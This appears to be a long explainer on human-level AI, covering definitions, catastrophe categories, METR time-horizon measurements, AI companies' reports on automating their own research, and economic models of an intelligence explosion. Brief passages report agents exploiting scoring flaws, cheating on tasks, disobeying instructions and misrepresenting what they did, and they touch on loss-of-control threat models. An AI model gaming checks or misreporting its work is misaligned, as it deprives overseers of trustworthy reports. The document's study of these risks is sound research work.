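# Human-level AI: automated research, mass job loss and the risk of global catastrophe

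## What is human-level AI, and what is it said to put at risk?

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical worker. Writers also call it artificial general intelligence (AGI) or high-level machine intelligence, though they don't always use these terms in the same sense. Such systems are central to arguments about AI and catastrophe. Many researchers expect them to take over research and engineering, displace workers on a large scale and make worldwide disasters easier to cause. Others accept one of these predictions and reject the rest.

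### Three tests

The definition above goes back to a survey in 2012 and 2013, in which the philosophers Müller and Bostrom asked about 550 people, most of them AI researchers or participants in AI conferences, when they expected "high-level machine intelligence". Of these, 170 replied. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) defined it as a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They avoided "human-level" because they found it elusive and thought it would put respondents off, but one expert still complained that nobody could say what a typical human is. Afterwards they wished they had explained "most", which could mean most of the professions on a list or the professions that most working people do. Many listed occupations employ few people, so a machine could master most of them without being able to do most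 workers' jobs.

AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, uses the same name for a much harder test. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers and asked most of them when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They told respondents to leave aside tasks where being human matters in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and to think about feasibility, not adoption.

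The Forecasting Research Institute polls a standing panel of AI experts and skilled forecasters. Under the definition in its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a commercially available system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. It may cost up to five times as much as the human labour. This definition is far stricter than Müller and Bostrom's on skill, more lenient than AI Impacts' on price, and excludes physical work.

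The shared name causes mistakes. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting literature, uses Müller and Bostrom's wording, "most human professions", to describe forecasts from AI Impacts, which had asked researchers about every task. Anyone who relies on the review will think the researchers gave dates for something much easier than they did.

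Even carefully worded questions can get inconsistent answers. AI Impacts asked a separate group of respondents when machines could fully automate every *occupation*, which ought to be nearly the same event as automating every task. In 2023, the date by which researchers saw a 50% chance of this was about 70 years later for occupations than for tasks. In the next round, from December 2024, the gap was still 56 years, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results. Grace and colleagues do not know why. They suggest that people may picture physical work when they hear "occupation" but not when they hear "task", or may think about adoption despite the instructions.

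Under looser definitions, some researchers say human-level AI already exists. In an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers by the trade publication Cybernews, 22.3% said there was already a system able to do a wide range of intellectual tasks as well as a well-trained person, according to Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). The poll is too small to settle the matter, but it shows how much the answer depends on the question.

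### Research without plumbing

A system that did every desk job superbly but couldn't fix a leaking pipe would fail the AI Impacts test for human-level AI. It could pass the Forecasting Research Institute's test, which doesn't count plumbing. Whether it would pass Müller and Bostrom's test depends on what "most" means.

One reason to expect such a lopsided machine is that much research work reaches a computer as text, code or data and leaves it in the same form. A program can run code, read the error message and try again a thousand times at little expense. A plumber works in a different house each day, often by touch, on parts fitted decades ago, and a failed attempt can flood the kitchen. A machine would also need a body to do this work, and a manufacturer would have to build each body separately. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, 80,000 Hours' review of expert forecasts, similarly says that because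 robotics lags, it might be harder for a system to meet a definition of AGI that includes robotics than to do remote office work or help with science.

AI researchers did not clearly foresee this. In the 2023 survey, they expected machines to be able to wire a new house in 17 years and to research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper in 19. When AI Impacts asked them to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, more chose one in computing and mathematics than in any other field. The automation of software work has since advanced quickly. By November 2026, the AI company Anthropic attributed more than 90% of the code it merged to its own model, Claude, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026). That is the company's own count, and writing code is only part of research.

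The tests above can mislead about risk in both directions. For example, a system could fail all of them and still do enough research to speed up technology.

### What counts as a catastrophe

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm to human well-being on a worldwide scale. An existential risk is the narrower risk of extinction, or of ruin so lasting that humanity never recovers. A plague that killed a tenth of the world's people would be a global catastrophe, but not an existential one if the survivors rebuilt. An existential catastrophe need not kill everyone. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) count a permanent dystopia as existential in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, and AI Impacts asks its respondents about extinction together with lasting and severe human disempowerment.

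There is no agreed threshold for how large a disaster must be to count as a catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute has asked about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population, or roughly 800 million people, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek summary of a Bloomberg article. The MIT AI Risk Initiative set its threshold at more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, as NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports. COVID-19 exceeded the MIT threshold for deaths several times over, and a single severe hurricane can exceed the one for financial losses. The two groups' probabilities of "catastrophic harm" are therefore not directly comparable.

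### The argument in four claims

Few writers set the whole case out in one place, but it runs roughly like this:

1. AI can do research and engineering work that now needs people.
2. Copies of such a system are cheap, so the research workforce can grow far beyond the number of human researchers, and technology advances faster.
3. The same systems, put to work in the rest of the economy, replace a large share of workers.
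4. The power and speed of these systems make design faults, misuse and accidents far more harmful than they were with earlier technology.

Unlike a human researcher, a trained AI model can be copied. A university needs many years to produce one more scientist, but once a developer has paid to train a model, each extra copy costs only the compute (hardware and running time) it uses. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of a world-class AI researcher, each working 100 times faster than a person. That would equal the labour of a million researchers, and they suggest it might fit decades of progress into a few months.

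The multiplication holds only if a shortage of labour is what limits research. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points to other bottlenecks: researchers have to manage ambiguous goals, and it takes a long time to learn whether a change to an algorithm improved a model. Even a million researchers would have to wait a month for the result of an experiment that takes a month to run.

The claims depend on one another less than they seem to. Copying AI systems at low cost speeds up research only if those systems can do research. Job loss does not require faster research, since a firm that can replace its accountants at lower cost has a reason to do so even if technology stops advancing. But it does require AI that can do many kinds of work, and employers who adopt it. A laboratory could automate its own research while nurses and plumbers kept their jobs. Automated research might solve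 robotics and so put plumbers' jobs at risk, but that further step needs its own argument.

Misuse can happen without mass job loss or an intelligence explosion, an AI-driven acceleration that packs years of AI progress into months or less. It requires a system that is good at one dangerous thing and a person who wants to use it. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment in which researchers took an AI system for designing medicines and changed it to reward toxicity instead of penalising it. Within six hours it had generated 40,000 candidate chemical warfare agents. The system could not have done any human job, which shows how narrow a dangerous tool can be. But it produced only designs, not substances, so the experiment is little evidence of how close anyone was to a weapon.

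Losing control of an AI requires much more. *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an early overview by the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), notes that it would seem to require a system of extremely broad scope that reasons across many domains and acts as an agent. Such a system identifies possible actions, predicts their consequences and chooses among them. An AI that only read scientific papers and proposed experiments might change the world greatly without posing that problem.

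Showing that research will not accelerate therefore does not address the worry about misuse. Likewise, fear of AI-assisted bioterrorism is not by itself a reason to expect mass unemployment.

### Design, misuse, accident

The last claim names three causes of harm. They differ in who intended what.

| Cause | Who intended what | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Poor design | The developers meant no harm. The system pursues the goal they built or trained into it, and the goal is faulty. | A factory AI with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible turns the Earth into paperclips. |
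| Misuse | A person means to do harm, and the system works as that person wishes. | Terrorists use an AI assistant to design a pathogen. |
| Accident | Nobody means harm. Something fails in how people set up, run, secure or connect the system. | Automated defence systems answer a false alarm with real attacks. |
| Borderline | Engineers meant to disable a safety feature. Nobody meant anyone to die. | An Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018. |

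The paperclip factory is a deliberately simplified thought experiment from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss the pathogen and false-alarm scenarios. Many writers use only two categories, misuse and accident, and count design faults as accidents. Separating design faults from accidents is useful because better security might stop a system from leaking out of a laboratory, but it does nothing about a system whose goal was wrong from the start.

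In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) use the Uber crash to argue against the whole scheme. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, which would have made the crash a plain technical accident. Investigators then found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the collision, but engineers had turned the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit.

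Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that the categories of misuse and accident identify only the last link in a chain of causes. They propose asking whether the risk would have been much lower if one person had behaved differently. If not, the cause is structural, meaning that it lies in the incentives and surroundings in which everyone acts. They give the example of the European railway system before the First World War. On one contested reading, interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise, which helped cause the war, although the trains ran as their builders intended and nobody misused them. The same could happen if AI made it easier to track a rival's nuclear missiles. A country that feared losing its ability to strike back might escalate first in a crisis, even if no AI system took part in the fighting.

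Labour displacement is another of their examples, but it fits none of the three causes in the table. Millions of people could lose their jobs because thousands of firms each made a sensible decision, without any malicious actor, malfunction or badly chosen goal. Hendrycks and colleagues allow for such cases by adding a fourth source of risk, the "AI race", which covers competition between companies and between armies.

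A separate category for structural risk has its own weakness, because most harms have some structural cause. The Uber crash, for example, was both an accident and a structural failure. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* concedes that the category overlaps with misuse and accident, and that its boundaries are vague if it includes only the cases where structure matters most.

In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher David Krueger (2023) objects to the word "accident" because it suggests an unforeseeable mishap, when the danger may be obvious and the developers may simply have failed to take it seriously. Several readers disagreed. One pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them. Another wanted to keep a word of this kind because newcomers tend to assume that a deadly AI must have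 had a murderous owner, however often he tells them otherwise. Krueger conceded that "unintentional" would be a better term in most cases. That seems right, since the three labels describe what people intended, not who deserves the blame.

### Where the idea comes from

Worries about job loss and about control are older than most of the technology. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) that automatic machines would compete with workers much as slave labour does, and would cause worse unemployment than in the 1930s. In a 1960 article he added that people who start a fast machine may be unable to step in before it finishes, so they should be sure its purpose is the one they really want.

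In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work could design better machines than people can, because designing machines is itself intellectual work. Those machines could then design better ones still, a process he called an intelligence explosion. He concluded that the first machine to surpass people in this way would be the last invention they needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

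Müller and Bostrom cite a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists that the AI pioneer Donald Michie published in 1973. Of those who answered a question on the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines, about half called the risk negligible and most of the others called it substantial.

By 2014, policy papers were covering the subject. *Unprecedented Technological Risks* (2014), a brief from the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre, listed AGI alongside synthetic biology, geoengineering and distributed manufacturing as a possible source of hundreds of millions or billions of deaths. Its short section on AGI already contains much of the present argument: software that people can copy and edit, rapid progress beyond the human level, a decisive advantage for whoever gets there first, and destructive accidents during development. The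 section does not mention unemployment. In an overview from about 2015, Open Philanthropy covered misuse and loss of control at some length and listed technological unemployment among the concerns it had "not examined closely".

Wiener's two worries had come to be treated separately, but Hendrycks and colleagues (2023) discussed them together, describing mass unemployment and automated AI research as results of competition between companies. Automated research has since become the more prominent concern. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), and 20 of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading laboratories.

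## How much research and engineering can AI now do on its own?

By late 2026, AI agents were writing most of the code at the leading AI companies and could finish many software tasks that take a skilled person several hours. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line.) People still chose the research questions, supplied most of the important ideas and corrected much of what the agents produced. The evidence is strongest for software and AI research, with far less for laboratory science and physical engineering.

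### Measuring AI in human hours

The best-known measure of what AI agents can do alone comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon. A model with a two-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours.

METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do the tasks. They have about five years' experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the length of most tasks is the geometric mean of the successful human times, which a single very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates.

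METR then gives each AI agent more than a hundred tasks and runs it six times on each. Agents sometimes exploit a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work, so software and human reviewers look for this and correct the scores. Finally, METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. (Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks AI progress.) One way to write the curve is:

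p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people. When agents succeed, they are typically several times faster. Giving a model many short tasks does not lengthen its horizon. A thousand one-hour maths problems still count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could split them up. METR's idea of a long task is closer to debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

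### From minutes to more than a working day

METR's original paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks and put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
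| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | tested March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The first four values are the January estimates. In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. The correction is small compared with the growth in the horizon, which increased about two-hundredfold in the three years from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6.

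The last row gives a lower bound. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The tasks in the original set took people between one second and 16 hours. If a model succeeds at most of the longest ones, METR has few failures for estimating where success drops to 50%, so the estimate depends on a handful of tasks and on the assumed shape of the curve relating success to task length.

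This problem had already appeared with Claude Opus 4.5. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that METR first estimated the model's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an upper limit of over 20 hours that METR thought was probably noise from limited data. The best-known measure of AI autonomy therefore cannot show whether the trend continued, sped up or slowed after Mythos.

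### Succeeding half the time

An even chance of success is a low standard for most work. When the standard is raised to 80%, the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 drops to 27 minutes, about the same as for older models. That of Claude Opus 4.6 drops from about 12 hours to 1 hour 10 minutes.

The formula above shows why the drop is so steep. Success at 80% means four successes for every failure, which happens when (h/t)^b equals 4. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 imply that b is about 0.6, so tasks have to be roughly ten times shorter for success to rise from 50% to 80%. As an illustration only, extending the same curve to 99% success would give a horizon of about 20 seconds. METR does not report 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short. METR also notes that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown along very similar trends, so newer models have so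 far become reliable at task lengths where earlier ones often failed.

Failures matter less when they are easy to spot. If a test shows at once that a program doesn't work, a user can discard it and run the agent again. But on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third, so repeated attempts help only with the rest.

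METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, since each is self-contained and has a clear goal that a computer can score. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. The people in the comparison were new to each task, like a recent hire or a freelance contractor, and an employee who already knew the code would often have needed less time. A 16-hour horizon therefore does not mean that a model can replace two days of an experienced engineer's work.

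*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that benchmarks mainly cover software engineering and provide much less evidence about how well AI can think of research ideas or decide which to pursue.

### What the AI companies report

Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures on the share of their own research that AI does. Unlike METR's tasks, these figures cover real work, but each company chose what to measure and measured it itself.

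Anthropic rates its research on a six-level scale from Epoch AI's taxonomy of AI research work. At AL0, AI plays no part, and AL1 and AL2 cover help that falls short of collaboration. At AL3 ("AI collaborates"), agents do large chunks of the work under close direction, while people make the decisions and put the pieces together. At AL4 ("AI leads"), an agent completes most of a task from a high-level request, and people supervise, correct its course and approve the result. AL5 is full autonomy.

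Between February and August 2026, the share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% to 26%, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. Anthropic reported no kind of work in which Claude was fully autonomous. However, *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* points out that agents might already lead every task in one line of research while people remain involved in most others, which an average could hide. In one Anthropic project, agents designed every experiment, and people's only meaningful role was to set the direction.

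Claude's share of merged code (code that the company has accepted into its software) rose from the low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026, and later passed 90%. This is a weaker measure of autonomy than the share of work that Claude leads, because an engineer who decides exactly what a program should do, and has Claude write every line, has still done much of the thinking. The AL4 figure measures autonomy more directly, but it depends on judgements about who led each piece of work, and Anthropic used its own models to make them.

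OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", a goal it had set a year earlier. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition does not include a required success rate. People stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, according to the same report. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, rather than an intern, by March 2028.

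OpenAI also counts "agent workdays", each of which is eight hours of an agent's running time. Its research organisation used less than one agent workday per human workday before June, 3.1 in mid-August and 5.7 by November. This ratio measures effort rather than results, since six agents that spend eight hours on a hopeless idea still add six workdays to the count. OpenAI cautions that such figures are easy to collect but hard to interpret, because nobody knows how closely they track research progress.

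Success rates are more informative. In November, OpenAI's follow-up report estimated that agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours on their own, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The average conceals large differences between kinds of work:

| Task | Agents' success rate on their own |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
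| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing the code that runs and serves models | 25% |

The second and fourth figures come from the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). It adds that OpenAI's staff may have changed which tasks they gave to agents as the models improved. The success rates understate the improvement if staff handed over harder work, and overstate it if staff learned which tasks suited the agents.

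OpenAI's success rates look low beside METR's. Claude Mythos Preview had at least an even chance of completing METR's tasks of up to 16 hours, yet months later OpenAI's agents finished fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks that researchers gave them. The numbers are not strictly comparable because the models, tasks and scoring all differ, but one would expect this gap if METR's tidy tasks make agents look more capable than they are in everyday research. Work that looks finished can also contain mistakes that take people a lot of work to fix, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

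The agents are still valuable to the people who use them. OpenAI asked 101 members of its research staff what they would give up to keep its best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its compute. When OpenAI asked where the main ideas behind its GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra models had come from, researchers in safety and in post-training (the later stages of training a model) credited all of them to people. Some pre-training researchers said they had developed parts of it with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said that an agent had suggested important ideas. Another still thought he was better than the agents at choosing which ideas to pursue, but he wasn't at all sure this would last.

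### What outsiders found

The companies have reasons both to exaggerate and to understate how much research their models can do. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in late 2026, and a model that does much of its developer's research might appeal to investors. In a risk report, by contrast, a company benefits from showing that its models cannot do such work.

METR found problems of this second kind in Anthropic's February report. Anthropic had argued, based partly on an internal survey about how people used Claude Opus 4.6, that there was very little risk of that model, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR judged the survey weak evidence because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also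 counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR still accepted the conclusion based on other evidence, including its own tests.

METR later spent 11 weeks studying research inside Anthropic and published its findings on 5 November 2026. It found that people remained in control and used AI mainly as a research assistant, though there were "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon", according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR also estimated how much AI had sped up Anthropic's progress, which is different from how much agents can do alone.

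This is better evidence than a company's own announcement, but outsiders can't check much of it. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that METR had concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself. In the same statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he conceded that Anthropic had "redacted a lot", citing commercial sensitivity and the risk of showing others how to speed up. METR takes no payment for its evaluations but depends on AI companies for access to their models, as its *Featured Research* page discloses.

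Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on whole research projects in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same result. Two papers are far too few to give a failure rate, but these tests show that an agent can do all the engineering for a study without producing research that experts in the subject accept.

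Other tests were more encouraging. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) describes an automated system that came up with ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a top machine-learning conference. Workshops generally set a lower bar than the main conference. In some situations, AI systems have also predicted better than human experts which research ideas would work. The same paper lists many failures. Agents sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks or misrepresent what they have done. GPT-6, OpenAI's leading model when the paper appeared in September 2026, failed some of the company's research debugging problems that experienced researchers could solve in hours or days.

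Weakness at debugging is telling because METR treats debugging as a typical long task. Unexpected things happen often in research, and an agent that can't find out why an experiment failed will need a person each time they do.

### Mathematics

Mathematics suits AI better than most sciences do. A proof needs no laboratory, and if someone writes it in a formal language, widely used software such as Lean can check every step. A mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, but that is usually much less work than checking a long proof by hand.

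In September 2026, OpenAI announced a computer-verified solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The problem asks whether the equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* reports that about 10,000 coordinated agents worked on it for 88 hours and generated 130 billion tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. A person reading full time would need thousands of years to read that much. The result is hard to compare with a human time horizon, because thousands of agents worked at once and nobody knows how long people would have taken.

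On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from the same unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026). Many came with formal proofs in Lean, but OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors. Mathematicians will need time to find out how many of those results are correct, new and interesting. The total of 722 manuscripts doesn't show how often the model tried and failed.

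OpenAI had given a similar warning when it published examples of its earlier GPT-5 model's contributions to science. It said that the examples were curated, not a systematic sample, and that the model could produce plausible-looking proofs that were wrong. Formal checking catches false proofs but doesn't correct for the selection of examples.

### Laboratories and workshops

Biologists have to grow cells, run an assay and wait to find out whether a hypothesis is true, because they have no tool like Lean that can check it within minutes. Chan, Winter and colleagues suggest that progress in such fields may depend on real-world feedback that is slower, noisier or more expensive than in mathematics and programming.

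A dispute over an enzyme system shows how hard it can be to say what an AI contributed to a discovery. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system, as Reuters reported. But a research group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude, according to The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). If the group is right, Claude built on years of other people's unpublished work. Human scientists also build on what colleagues tell them, so Claude's contribution could still be useful, but the case would be poor evidence that AI can make discoveries in biology on its own.

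METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a similar method to tasks beyond software development, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, though often with less reliable data. It found similar exponential growth but very different horizons. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude (factors of ten) across all economically valuable work. A model that can handle a day of programming might therefore manage only minutes of some other job.

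Much of engineering is also closer to laboratory work than to programming. An agent can design a pump, simulate the flow through it and write the software that controls it. But someone has to build the pump and run it for a month to find out whether the seal leaks in that time. METR's software tasks involve no building or physical testing, so even a very long time horizon on them is not evidence that AI could do that part of an engineer's job.

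## Would automated research make technology advance much faster?

AI has already begun to speed up the development of AI. METR's autumn 2026 study of Anthropic found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. If AI did all the research, software progress could speed up much more or fade, depending on whether the supply of AI researchers grows faster than ideas get harder to find. Progress in machines, materials and medicines would probably speed up less, because someone has to build and test them.

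### A model of research

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) starts from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In this model, the flow of new ideas depends on the number of researchers and how much they have already discovered. More researchers find more ideas, but doubling their number may not double the ideas, because some of them duplicate each other's work. Past discoveries can help, as when engineers use one generation of chips to design the next. They can also make progress harder, because researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first and leave the difficult ones.

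In symbols:

new ideas per year = (research labour)^λ × (existing technology)^(1−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) sets how much extra researchers add to the flow of ideas. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the flow if λ is 1, but raises it by only 62% if λ is 0.7. The exponent β (beta) sets how quickly progress gets harder as technology advances. Dividing both sides of the equation by existing technology gives the growth rate, which is (research labour)^λ / (existing technology)^β. If β is 0.5 and the number of researchers is fixed, each doubling of technology cuts the growth rate by 29%.

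When people do the research, the only way to increase research labour is to train and hire more of them, which is slow. But better software can increase the number of AI researchers without more chips. If it halves the computing needed to run each one, the same chips can run twice as many. Research labour then grows in proportion to technology, and technology's growth rate becomes proportional to (existing technology)^(λ−β). Each doubling of technology multiplies that rate by 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes less time if λ is larger than β and more time if λ is smaller.

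The ratio λ/β is the returns to research effort, r. Here are two made-up cases, both with β at 0.5 and a first doubling that takes 12 months:

| | λ = 0.7 (r = 1.4) | λ = 0.35 (r = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second doubling | 10.4 months | 13.3 months |
| Third doubling | 9.1 months | 14.8 months |
| Tenth doubling | 3.4 months | 30.6 months |
| All ten doublings | 5.8 years | 16.7 years |

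In both cases, AI does all the research and the AI workforce grows about a thousandfold over the ten doublings. Yet when r is 0.7, progress keeps slowing down. As Cunningham and colleagues point out, automating research need not cause an intelligence explosion if ideas get harder to find quickly enough, although I. J. Good thought one would "unquestionably" follow.

The faster case can't go on forever either. Its doubling times shrink so quickly that, according to the formula, technology would become infinite in less than eight years. In their September 2026 paper on intelligence explosions, Chan and colleagues give two reasons why this is impossible: researchers have to solve some problems in sequence, and hardware can run only so fast. As software approaches its physical limits, r must fall below 1, but nobody knows how far away those limits are.

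The table also leaves out the sudden jump in labour when automation becomes complete. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens a day. In one benchmark, models used about 500,000 tokens on a task of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues assume that an expert-level AI would cost about as much to run as today's models, and they allow for a tenfold error either way. Even two million would be far more than the few thousand researchers the leading companies employ.

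With λ at 0.7, a thousandfold increase in labour would make progress 126 times faster. There is little reason to trust this figure, because economists have checked such models only against growth of a few per cent a year, and nobody has seen a research field gain a thousand times as many workers at once.

### Is r above 1?

Chan and colleagues take their estimates of r from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who used historical data from three subfields of AI research. The central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, which would mean acceleration. But the 90% intervals are wide: 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. In two of the three subfields, the data are therefore also compatible with progress that fades.

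Chan and colleagues average the central estimates, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. They start from a recent estimate that software improvements alone double training efficiency every 4.5 months. Each later doubling would take about 76% as long as the one before, and after about 17 months progress would be ten times as fast as today.

The speed depends on the gap between λ and β as well as on r. With a λ of 0.7 and a β of 0.5, r is almost the same but the gap is smaller, so a tenfold speed-up from the same starting point would take about 31 months.

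An average λ of 1.40 is also odd. It means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies their output by 2.6, when duplicated work should make output less than double. Chan and colleagues note that compute grew rapidly during the years in question, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from more chips. In that case, r would be lower if the number of AI researchers grew while the stock of chips stayed fixed.

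Other errors could make the estimates too high or too low. Most leave out improvements made after a model's main training, and including them would raise r. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting people who had published papers, and defining the field too narrowly or too broadly could bias the result in either direction. The estimates also measure how efficiently developers *train* models, whereas the number of AI researchers a company can deploy depends on the cost of *running* them.

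Cunningham and colleagues get a lower figure by a simpler method. When technology grows at a steady rate, the return to research equals that growth rate divided by the growth rate of research effort. They assume that the efficiency of training algorithms triples each year and that staff and experimental compute at the leading companies grow at about the same pace, so the return is roughly 1. Research effort here includes chips as well as people, and adding researchers without adding chips would presumably achieve less. Because the estimates are so close to 1, a modest error is enough to switch the model's prediction between an explosion and a slowdown.

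### The strength of the loop today

AI can help people do research before it does all of it. Better models make researchers more productive, researchers find better algorithms, and better algorithms produce better models. Cunningham and colleagues ask how strong this feedback loop must be for progress to keep speeding up without more people or compute, an outcome they call self-sustaining acceleration.

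To answer this, they multiply three numbers. The first is the return to research, which they put at 1. The second is how much a gain in algorithmic efficiency improves a model, measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. They estimate that making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points. The third is how much each extra point raises research productivity. The product exceeds 1 only if each point raises productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

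Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. By this calculation, Anthropic would have reached self-sustaining acceleration if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

The best available estimate is that each extra point makes engineers about 9% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not shown that AI made engineers any faster. In 2026, Anthropic staff said that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. A gain of 15% a point would have made them more than nine times as productive.

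Cunningham and colleagues think the staff very likely exaggerated, so the true average may be lower than 9%. But the 9% is an average over more than a year, and newer models probably add more per point than older ones did. The researchers do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

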